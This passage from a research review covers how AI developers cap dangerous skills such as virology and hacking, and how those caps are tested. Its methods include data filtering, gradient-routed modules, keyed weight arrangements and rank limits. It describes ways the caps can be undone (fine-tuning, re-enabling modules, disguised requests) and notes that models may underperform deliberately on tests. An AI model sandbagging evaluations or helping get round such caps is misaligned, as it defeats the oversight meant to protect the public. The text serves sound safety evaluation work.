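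Very different models can also have the same average score. By the earlier formula, a score of 50% on a four-option test fits a model that reliably answers a third of the questions and guesses the rest, but it fits a model with vague knowledge of all the material equally well. Training towards plausible mistakes at least teaches the model what to output when it is wrong, which RMU does not.

Song and colleagues tried two ways to restore the lost skill. One was to retrain the model on the forgotten questions and their correct answers. The other was to have a stronger model tutor it, explaining its mistakes over several rounds, and to fine-tune it on that conversation before it tried the question again. Both methods raised accuracy at every dose, but not to the original level, and the remaining gap was wider at doses of 30% and above.

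Recovering knowledge through tutoring is a strength in a simulated pupil, because the human student can see the pupil improve, but it would be a failure in a cap on a dual-use skill. In one example, the model first claimed that a Python command hides an error for security reasons, and after tutoring it correctly explained that the command links the error to its cause.

Models with a 10% dose began to improve in the first few rounds of tutoring, while those with 30% or 50% first gave wrong answers for long stretches. The larger doses may have removed the knowledge more thoroughly, or those models may have had more to relearn. Comparing them with a model that had never learned Python would have shown which, but the experiment did not include one.

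## Leaving the skill out of training or confining it to removable parts

Data filtering removes material on a subject from the training data, so the skill stays out of the weights and there is nothing to unlearn. Some newer methods train the model on the subject but keep what it learns in a part of the network that the developer can switch off.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without dual-use biology. A careful check of hundreds of millions of documents would be slow and expensive, so their filter has two stages:

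1. A program searches each document for words from a list that a language model drew up from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these words and stay in the training data.
2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those that resemble the sensitive material, while keeping general biology.

The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. For most of the training, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list flagged, about 8% of the total. One version used the classifier for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.4% to 5.0%.

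Deep Ignorance tested the filtered models on the biology questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, so the paper dropped those that other models could guess from the options alone. A second version of the test removed the options and compared the probability the model gave to each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no apparent loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

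The researchers then tried to teach the models the subject by fine-tuning them on the sensitive documents for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, whereas earlier defences had broken within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's internal activity, but it did not raise the filtered models' biology scores. This is good evidence that filtering leaves no hidden skill to uncover. By contrast, ten harmless passages were enough to restore most of an unlearned model's score.

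Teaching the model the subject still takes little compute. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain than compute, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle is greater for subjects whose key documents are scarce than for subjects anyone can study from published papers.

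A filtered model can also still use knowledge supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that non-experts would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A user who has found the right passage could often read it themselves, so the model's extra help may be small. That help would matter more if the model could combine many papers into a plan, which the questions did not test.

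Filtering seems to keep facts out of a model better than it does habits. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic but can learn a technical fact only from the few documents that contain it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to weaken the filtered models' knowledge of biology further by training them on documents that another model had rewritten to contain false biology. The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly, but they often raised the models' test scores. The researchers speculate that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess.

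### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

Filtering requires a developer to sort the whole dataset and train a new model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* describes a less demanding method based on distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher).

An experiment with models of 100 million parameters began with one trained on English and Korean and another trained only on English. The researchers trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. But when they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three had nearly the same outputs before fine-tuning,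 so the difference in speed came from the bilingual model's original weights.

A developer can therefore apply ordinary unlearning first and then distil the result into a fresh network. The fresh network (the student) learns to copy the behaviour of the unlearned model (the teacher) without acquiring the knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights. Only the unlearning step needs labelled examples, about 0.01% of the pretraining data. The result depends on how well the unlearning is done. In a test on arithmetic, one teacher lost much of its ability to add and subtract while unlearning multiplication and division, and its student relearned the removed skills more easily than the students of better teachers did.

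Starting from random weights costs nearly as much as training a new model, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and letting distillation repair it:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × β × noise

Here α sets how much of the old weight to discard and β sets the size of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.212. A higher α made the skill harder to relearn but required more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the resulting model matched a perfectly filtered one with 60–80% of the computing. The setting changes how hard the skill is to restore but doesn't change how much of it the model shows.

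The evidence from a realistic model is weaker. The researchers applied a mild version, with α at 0.25, to Gemma-2-2B and tested it on the WMDP questions. It slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, a trade-off similar to that of other methods. The researchers attribute this to insufficient repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as pretraining used. A company that already distils its large models into cheaper ones could add the unlearning step at little extra cost.

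### A removable module for each subject

A developer who wants to give some users virology skills, others cybersecurity skills and most users neither would need to train a separate model on filtered data for each group. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get all the versions from one training run with a method they call gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

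Each layer of a language model contains a block of artificial neurons called an MLP. GRAM adds a smaller block, or module, to every layer for each sensitive subject. The output of the combined block is

h_out = E_core(h_in) + Σ m_i × E_i(h_in)

where E_core is the main block, E_i is the module for subject i, and m_i is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. During training, the subject of each batch of text determines which parts of the model make the prediction and which parts learn from it. These are the settings for the main experiment, where "core" means everything outside the modules:

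| Training text | Parts that predict | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, plus one random module 20% of the time | The same parts |
| Virology | Core and the virology module | The virology module every time, the core 50% of the time |
| Cybersecurity | Core and the cybersecurity module | The cybersecurity module every time, the core 50% of the time |

Training on virology text never changes the cybersecurity module, and half of that text leaves the core unchanged too. Most virology-specific knowledge should therefore end up in the virology module. Using random modules on general text trains the model to work whether or not a module is present. The developer can then remove a subject by switching off or deleting its module.

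### Measuring what remains

Roland and colleagues score the models by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Equal differences in loss can represent very different amounts of training, so they convert each loss into a compute ratio:

CR = (training the baseline needed to reach this loss) / (training in the baseline's whole run)

The baseline is an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 1 means the model predicts a subject as well as the baseline, and 0.5 means it does as well as the baseline did halfway through training. Roland and colleagues read the amounts off a fitted curve, in which the loss after s steps is

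L(s) = A × (s + s₀)^(−a)

If a is 0.1 and s₀ is negligible, a model whose loss is 5% above the baseline's final loss has a ratio of 1.05⁻¹⁰, or about 0.61. A small difference in loss can therefore correspond to more than a third of the training.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. The training data was 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. There were five versions of the model, one with no specialist subject and four with one each. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, with MaxEnt, which is an unlearning method applied after training, and with adapters, which are small add-ons trained separately on top of a filtered model.

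In the recovery test, they fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from a removed subject, about half a million tokens in all. They went through the passages up to 200 times and kept the best result. Roland and colleagues report these average compute ratios:

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
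| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering with adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt had the lowest score on removed subjects before the recovery test and by far the highest afterwards. GRAM came close to filtering on both measures. It scored higher than filtering on the subjects kept, possibly in part because it trained the model on the specialist texts three or four times as often.

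GRAM and filtering stayed close as the models grew. This table covers the versions that kept only virology:

| Parameters | Filtering, removed | Filtering, after recovery test | GRAM, removed | GRAM, after recovery test | Recovery sample as share of a subject's training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 1.05 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 22% |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 5% |
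| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 1.3% |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.2% |

The larger models look much harder to restore, but the last column explains part of the trend. Every model received the same half-million tokens, while the baseline's training text on each subject grew about a hundredfold. An attacker with a fixed supply of documents would face the same limit, but an attacker with more could recover more of the skill. The results at 2 and 5 billion parameters also come from single runs.

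Larger models predict text on the removed subjects better than smaller models do, even though the ratios fall. The ratios fall because larger models are further behind a baseline of their own size. A cap that holds a model to 42% of the baseline's training could therefore allow more skill with each generation.

### General ability sets a floor

A model keeps some skill in a subject after that subject is removed. Roland and colleagues also trained small models on children's stories labeled by topic, and gave four of the 48 topics their own modules. In a version that kept stories about aliens, the score on stories about deadlines was still 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without the deadline stories. A story about a deadline has characters, grammar and a plot like any other story, so a model that has learned to tell stories can predict most of it.

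Turning off the alien module changed what the model wrote. Given an opening in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring outside, the model wrote about an alien with the module on and about tiny robots working in the fields with it off.

The more a skill overlaps with the model's other skills, the less it falls. In the 800-million-parameter model, switching off the Lisp module left a ratio of 0.07, while switching off the cybersecurity module left 0.76. Lisp looks unlike most other code, whereas a paper on computer security probably shares much of its vocabulary and reasoning with the general papers and code in the core data. To lower the cybersecurity skill much further, a developer would have to remove related subjects too, and the model would lose skills it was supposed to keep. Virology is likely to pose the same problem because it overlaps with the rest of biology.

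Developers can also choose a level above this floor. Instead of switching a module fully on or off, they can multiply its output by a number t between 0 and 1:

h_out = E_core(h_in) + t × E_i(h_in)

As t increased from 0 to 1, skill in the subject rose steadily from the floor to about the baseline's level, while performance on general text hardly changed. Adapters worked the same way. Roland and colleagues measured only loss, so a developer who wanted to set a model to the level of a second-year biology student would still need to test several values of t on exam questions.

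### Missing labels and combined subjects

All of this assumes that the developer knows which subject each text belongs to. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering kept the unlabelled texts in the training data as general text, so the filtered model learned the sensitive subjects anyway and scored 0.85 on them. GRAM switched on and trained every module when it processed unlabelled text, and it scored only 0.60 on those subjects once the modules were off.

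They suspect that the labelled half is enough to make each module specialise, after which unlabelled texts on the same subject mostly change that module. The recovery test raised GRAM's score to 0.76, so a fair amount of the knowledge was easier to restore than one would expect from the first figure. The labels were also missing at random, whereas a real filter might consistently overlook the same kinds of text.

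A developer can turn four modules on or off in 16 combinations. GRAM's virology score fell from 0.99 with only the virology module on to 0.95 with all four on. The adapters interfered with one another more, and their score fell from 0.95 to 0.78.

Training the five versions with filtering takes five runs, while GRAM takes one. Adapters give the same fivefold reduction, and a developer who needs only one restricted model could train it with a single filtered run instead. Roland and colleagues have not tested GRAM with post-training, which might blur the separation between modules. Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, has not applied GRAM to production models.

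### A secret arrangement of the weights

GRAM protects a published model only if the developer deletes the sensitive modules first, because anyone with the complete weights can switch those modules on. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tiered language model, in which the developer publishes all the weights but keeps secret how to arrange some of them.

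Their key is a list of swaps. Each one exchanges two components in different layers, either two neurons or two attention heads, which relate words to one another. Together they move about 5% of the model's weights without changing any of the values. Anyone can run the published model, and someone with the key can rearrange it to use the private skills. The key for the larger test model is about 13 kilobytes.

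Swapping parts of a finished model wrecks it, so the developer has to train both arrangements together:

1. In pretraining, the model reads public text in both arrangements. The swappable weights learn only from errors in the keyed arrangement, while the rest learn from errors in both. The public model therefore learns not to depend on weights it cannot adjust.
2. In fine-tuning, only the swappable weights change. They learn the private material in the keyed arrangement, and a penalty discourages any change in the public model's behaviour.

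The loss in the second stage is

L = L_private + β × KL

where the KL term measures how far the public model's predictions have moved from what they were after pretraining, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

El Feghali and colleagues built models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. In the larger one, the keyed arrangement learned Spanish while the public arrangement did not improve at it. They then taught the smaller model biographies of 400 invented people, giving each person's age, profession, hobby and salary. Only the keyed arrangement could recall any of these details, and it recalled all of them.

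They tried three ways to extract the biographies without the full key:

- They fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies and tested it on the other half. It learned the first half as quickly as a model that had never held any of them, but scored zero on the second half even after 100 passes through the data.
- They applied random parts of the key. The model recalled almost nothing until they had more than 90% of the swaps.
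- They looked for the swappable weights by size. This gave a rough idea of which weights belonged to the key, but not where each should go.

The fine-tuning result is much better than those for password locks and most unlearning. However, the model learned the biographies through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger had found that unlearning also looks more durable on facts learned that way. El Feghali and colleagues also did not test a structured search for the right arrangement. Such a search might not need any private facts, because both arrangements were trained on ordinary text and an attacker could check whether a guessed swap improves the model's predictions of such text.

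The key also doesn't stop an attacker who already has the private material, as the quick learning of the first half shows. The method still depends on data filtering, because the developer must keep that material out of pretraining for the public model to lack that knowledge. If the key leaks, it will unlock every downloaded copy.

Training the keyed arrangement at one step in 20 adds only about 5% to the computing needed for pretraining. In a separate comparison, the public model needed about 6% more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. El Feghali and colleagues also made a version with three keys, each adding one more language. This gives a developer several levels of access, but each level adds a separate body of knowledge rather than setting a degree of skill in one subject.

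### Varying the rank

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, get a graded series of abilities by limiting the calculations a model can perform. The weights in each layer form large grids of numbers called matrices. They rewrite each matrix as a sum of simple pieces and let the operator choose how many to use:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Here each b is a column of numbers, each a is a row, and g is the number of pieces, so the matrix's rank is at most g. If the first three pieces contribute 5, 2 and 0.5 to some output, the result is 7.5 when g is 3 and 5 when g is 1. A higher g includes all the pieces used at a lower g.

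Removing parts of a model that learned to use all of them can make it unreliable. Rauba and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model at full rank and at a randomly chosen lower rank in every training step. In related work, Rauba and van der Schaar halved the computation a model needed to produce answers and lost only five percentage points of accuracy (*Deep Hierarchical Learning with Nested Subspace Networks for Large Language Models*). That is useful for saving money, but it also shows that greatly reducing a model's computation can reduce its skill only slightly.

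A single low setting would tend to weaken many of the model's skills, but a developer usually wants to weaken only one. Rauba and colleagues report that they could suppress chosen skills with limited damage to others. In their design, one program examines each request and another sets the rank for it. Someone who can only send prompts cannot change g directly, but might get a higher setting by disguising a dangerous request as harmless.

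El Feghali and colleagues point out that the method assumes the developer runs the model. If the weights were published, they would contain every piece of every matrix, so anyone who downloaded them could set g to its maximum without any training.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Can the developer choose the level? | Recovering the skill from the weights | Extra cost | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
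| Data filtering | No | Teach the subject | Under 1% for the filter, plus a full training run per version | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Distillation after unlearning | No | Almost as hard as after filtering, in small models | 60–80% of retraining | 100 million parameters, or 2 billion for a mild version |
| GRAM | Yes, above the floor | Switch the module on, or teach the subject if the module is gone | Little, for any number of versions | 5 billion parameters |
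| Tiered language models | Only by adding tiers | Obtain the key, or teach the subject | Roughly 5–10% | 650 million parameters |
| Variable rank | Yes | Raise the rank | Fine-tuning an existing model | Existing pretrained models |

Filtering the training data or deleting a GRAM module before release gives the most reliable protection when a developer publishes a model's weights. If the model stays on the developer's computers, GRAM is more flexible because the same weights can provide either expert or mediocre skill in virology. Users who can only send prompts can't turn the module up, but they can still paste in papers the model wasn't trained on.

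Publishing a model with an intermediate level of skill is harder. A developer could set t to 0.5 and store the weakened module in the published weights, but anyone could restore the full skill by doubling the module's output. It might work better to train the module on only part of the subject, or to publish only the first few pieces of each matrix. Either version would need its own recovery test, since a model with part of the skill may learn the rest quickly.

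## Testing whether a capped model stays below its level

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability, because it is only the best result the testers got. A cap is an upper bound, so it must also hold when other people use better prompts, more computing power or more patience. One reliable score above the chosen level shows that the cap has failed, but low scores can't prove that it holds, however many there are. OpenAI treats "any one-time capability elicitation in a frontier model" as a lower bound in its safety framework, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

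A developer who concludes from low scores that a cap works is assuming that the testers were at least as skilled as the people the cap is meant to stop. The developer is also assuming that the test tasks fairly represent the real ones, and that users won't have tools or computing power that the testers lacked. The last assumption is that the model performed as well as it could, though a model may recognise a test or underperform deliberately.

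### What sixty failures allow

Suppose testers give a model the same task 60 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the tries are independent, the probability of 60 failures is (1 − p)^60. The highest success rate that fits this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the probability 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The model could therefore still succeed 4.9% of the time. That is a small risk if a user asks once. But a user who asks 20 times, and can tell a right answer from a wrong one, would succeed at least once with probability

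1 − (1 − 0.049)^20 ≈ 0.63

Testers would need to see about 1,170 failures in a row to show that a user with 20 tries would succeed no more than 5% of the time. The user's ability to check answers matters as much as the number of tries. A user who can't check them may have one right answer among the 20 but can't tell which it is.

The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success, which is rarely true when a test covers several tasks. Sixty tries might be five tries at each of 12 problems. If the model either can or can't solve a given problem, five failures at it give no more information than one, so the 60 failures count as only 12. The same formula then gives an upper bound of 22% on the share of such problems the model can solve.

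Differences between tasks also make retries less useful than the formula suggests. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), the open-weight model Qwen3-14B solved 2.0% of a set of hacking challenges in one try and 3.0% in two. If all the challenges had been equally hard, two tries would have solved almost 4.0%. After fine-tuning, the model solved 7.7% in one try and 9.6% in two, compared with the 14.8% expected in two tries if the challenges were equally hard. For a user who keeps repeating the same kind of request, retries could therefore raise an average success rate of 4.9% to 63% at most. A user who learns from each failure and changes approach might do better.

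A more serious problem is that 60 failures with one prompt only show that the success rate with that prompt is low. A password-locked model might fail all 60 times and then succeed once someone typed the password or fine-tuned it on a single example. Testers learn more by trying many different methods than by repeating one.

### Retries, longer runs and tools

A model's measured level also depends on the resources testers allow it, much as a chess engine's rating depends on its hardware and time limit. Testers usually set a token budget for each task, covering everything the model reads and writes, and stop the run when the budget runs out.

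The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' cybersecurity skill by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the estimated horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

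An attacker could easily afford such budgets. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 points per doubling, a model that looked safely below a 20% limit when tested with 2 million tokens would pass it at around 14 million.

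The gains are smaller in some other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI larger budgets than published tests typically allow, and let them submit up to 999 answers per run. These are the average gains, in points:

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers |
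|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

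The two kinds of gain overlap, so they can't be added together. Scores on the software tests rose little with a larger budget, partly because the usual budgets were already large. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, raising the budget to 10 million improved performance by about 25%.

In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised its score by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. A user who can check answers can give the model the same feedback, so a test without feedback may underestimate how well the model could perform for that user.

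McFadyen and colleagues also measured whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out:

g = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀ 2

g is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they treat anything below 1 as nearly flat. If a model scores 40% with 5 million tokens and 41% with 10 million, g is 1/log₁₀(2), or about 3.3, so its score is still rising. Scores were still rising for all six models on TerminalBench and for all ten that AISI had tested on short hacking challenges.

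A capped model's score should flatten out below the chosen level as testers allow more effort, but a flat curve is good evidence only about the kind of effort they varied. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget, yet repeated answers still added 14 points.

The token budget also has to suit the length of the tasks the cap is meant to prevent. In tests by AISI and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, the tokens needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long task takes billions. A run that stops at 10 million tokens therefore can't show that a model is unable to do a week's expert work. Newer models also make better use of large budgets, so a budget that was enough for last year's model may be too small for this year's.

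Tools and agent software can add further skill. Agent software, often called scaffolding, runs a model in a loop so that it can take an action, see the result and decide what to do next. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model won't show what it could do with such software. A small fine-tuning run also doesn't show what a very large one could teach the model.

Including a search tool in the test matters most when a developer has left a subject out of the training data, because the model can still use documents it finds. A test without search would measure the knowledge in the model's weights but not the help it could give a user.

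### What a sound test reports

Suppose a developer wants two models to answer 40% of the questions in a virology test correctly, and considers 60% dangerous. Some invented results show why the ordinary score is not enough:

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 40% | 40% |
| Best of many prompts | 42% | 46% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 harmless examples | 42% | 62% |
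| After fine-tuning on 1,000 expert examples | 55% | 75% |
| Comparison model that never had the skill, after the same 1,000 examples | 54% | 54% |

Both models hit the target level. Model B's cap is easy to remove, because training on ten examples that teach it no virology raises its score above 60%. The cap may still hold against people who can only send prompts. Model A's cap is harder to remove, because the model learns the skill about as fast as one that never had it.

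Even so, Model A's score after fine-tuning is only about 5 points below the 60% limit. If the test has 400 questions, sampling error alone could account for that gap. An attacker with 10,000 expert examples might well push both Model A and the comparison model past 60%. The result therefore supports only the claim that Model A stays below 60% against someone with up to 1,000 examples of that quality.

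Others can check a claim that a capped model stays below its level only if the developer reports what access the testers had, how much data and computing they used for fine-tuning, and how many training settings they tried. The main result should be the highest score from these tests. Training a comparison model can be expensive, and Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts costs less.

The margin has to cover whatever the testers left out. If they allowed one answer per question, the gains of 6 to 17 points from repeated answers in McFadyen and colleagues' study suggest that a 5-point margin is too small. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) recommends conservative thresholds partly because some attackers have better material than the testers. A government, for example, might use a private collection of software vulnerabilities to fine-tune a model more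 effectively.

They also describe how to choose a practically meaningful threshold. Testers would give the same tasks to technically skilled people with no security training and to cybersecurity apprentices, both with only internet search to help them. The model is a concern if it can raise the first group to the apprentices' level. Such experiments are an imperfect guide because volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

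Measuring the uncapped model as well can show how much skill the cap removed, but only if the test is hard enough for that model. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's suite of short cybersecurity tests, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. Those tasks take a person up to 12 hours. Such a test could still show whether a cap holds at a lower level.

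### What regulators and developers ask for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers much of this. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code or in another way. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

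The code requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools and larger computing budgets. They must be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model, and must test it with at least the tools and software it will have in ordinary use. Developers who rely on a safeguard must also test how well it withstands attacks, including jailbreaking and fine-tuning.

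Testers also need adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. They need enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and the code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most tests.

However, its rules on testing do not require a comparison model that never had the skill, or a measure of how much effort it takes to recover the skill. A developer could run a fine-tuning attack and report that the model stayed below the limit, and readers could not tell whether the cap was hard to undo or the attack was weak.

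The code also lets a developer avoid some requirements by showing that a new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, which could be a problem for capped models. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, allowing for a wide enough safety margin. A model with a thin cap could meet that condition while retaining much more skill than the older one. Another condition is that no known difference between the models materially increases the risk, so a developer who knew that the cap was thin couldn't rely on the scores alone.

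Companies have varied widely in how much they disclose about elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Five (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) had reported nothing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported using tools and repeated attempts. Google DeepMind allowed 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests.

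Anthropic and OpenAI also tested "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual training to refuse. OpenAI did not specify which tests used them. Testing these versions can reveal skills that a model would otherwise refuse to show, but if a developer had capped a skill by unlearning, they would also need to try to restore that skill.

The companies' own frameworks rely more on judgement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated tests that the company can run often, combined with occasional in-depth studies by experts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. The policy instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, and commits Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports that include its test results.

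Anthropic's policy says that for models that could significantly help people make chemical or biological weapons, the argument should cover both misuse of the company's products and theft of the weights. These risks require different evidence, because a thief could spend as long as they liked fine-tuning the model.

### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long used safety cases in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. The simplest kind for AI is an inability argument, the claim that a model is too weak to cause unacceptable harm even with every restriction removed.

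*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out six premises for this argument, several of which fail if the developer has reduced a skill only superficially. In the table, a red team is a group of testers who act as attackers, and a proxy task is a safe task that stands in for a dangerous one.

| Premise | What a thin reduction does to it |
|---|---|
| The red team has identified how people or AI systems could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted the model | Nothing |
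| A model that can't do the proxy tasks can't cause those harms | May break it, if the reduction affects the proxy tasks more than the real skill |
| The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them | Breaks it, because fine-tuning restores the skill |
| Fine-tuning reliably brings out the relevant skills | Breaks it, if the reduction resists the testers' training method but not others |
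| The model will stay incapable as it learns or as people modify it | Breaks it for anyone who can fine-tune the model |
| The red team is about as good as users and AI systems at finding harmful strategies | Nothing |

Goemans and colleagues use hacking challenges as a proxy for real attacks, on the premise that success at the challenges should predict success at the attacks. This may be a fair assumption for ordinary models, which learn both kinds of skill together. But training a model to do badly on hacking challenges could weaken the link, leaving a model that fails the challenges and can still attack real systems. Testers can reduce this risk by using tasks that were not used to create the cap and that differ in format from those that were.

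The experiments with password-locked models support the premise that fine-tuning brings out hidden skills. The evidence is weaker when the model's skills exceed those of the people who write the fine-tuning examples, and these skills could include some of the most dangerous.

Even a deep reduction in skill can't guarantee that fine-tuning will never restore it, because a capable model can probably learn the skill with enough training. The developer therefore has to state how much training the safety case covers and explain why attackers are unlikely to exceed it. The case has to account for how much training would restore the skill and how scarce good training material is.

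Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers had not intended. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company argued that such harm requires both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of the model's own circumstances. It then used proxy tasks to argue that the model lacked at least one of these skills. If a harm requires two skills, a developer needs to cap only one, and might be able to choose the one with fewer legitimate uses.

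A developer can sometimes argue that a model lacks an ability without relying on failed tests. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose design and training data show that it can't process audio. Data filtering could support a weaker argument of this kind. If a model was never trained on a set of scarce technical documents, its developer has some reason to think it lacks the information in them, though it might still infer some of the content from related material.

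Refusal training can't support an inability argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists refusals as an example of an intrinsic limit, next to the claim that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". That claim doesn't hold for a system that relies on refusals, because fine-tuning can easily remove them.

Refusals and other thin reductions fit better in what safety researchers call a control argument. The developer accepts that the model has the dangerous skill, but argues that restrictions prevent people from using that skill. The argument requires evidence that jailbreaks don't work well enough to matter, that customers can't fine-tune away the restrictions and that nobody will steal the weights. A developer that publishes the weights can't make this argument, because it no longer controls what people do with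 the model.

Control arguments are likely to become more common as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first and have to give them up once their models crossed dangerous thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A deep cap on cybersecurity skill would be one way to make an inability argument possible again for such a model, but the developer would have to show that the cap survives serious attempts to restore the skill.

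## Giving different users different levels of capability

A developer that runs its own model can leave the full skill in the weights and control how much of it each user gets. By the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were doing this for cybersecurity and had started doing it for biology.

### Who gets what

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company released the same underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Anyone can pay to use Fable, whose safeguards block or limit its work in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos costs the same and has looser safeguards, but only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it.

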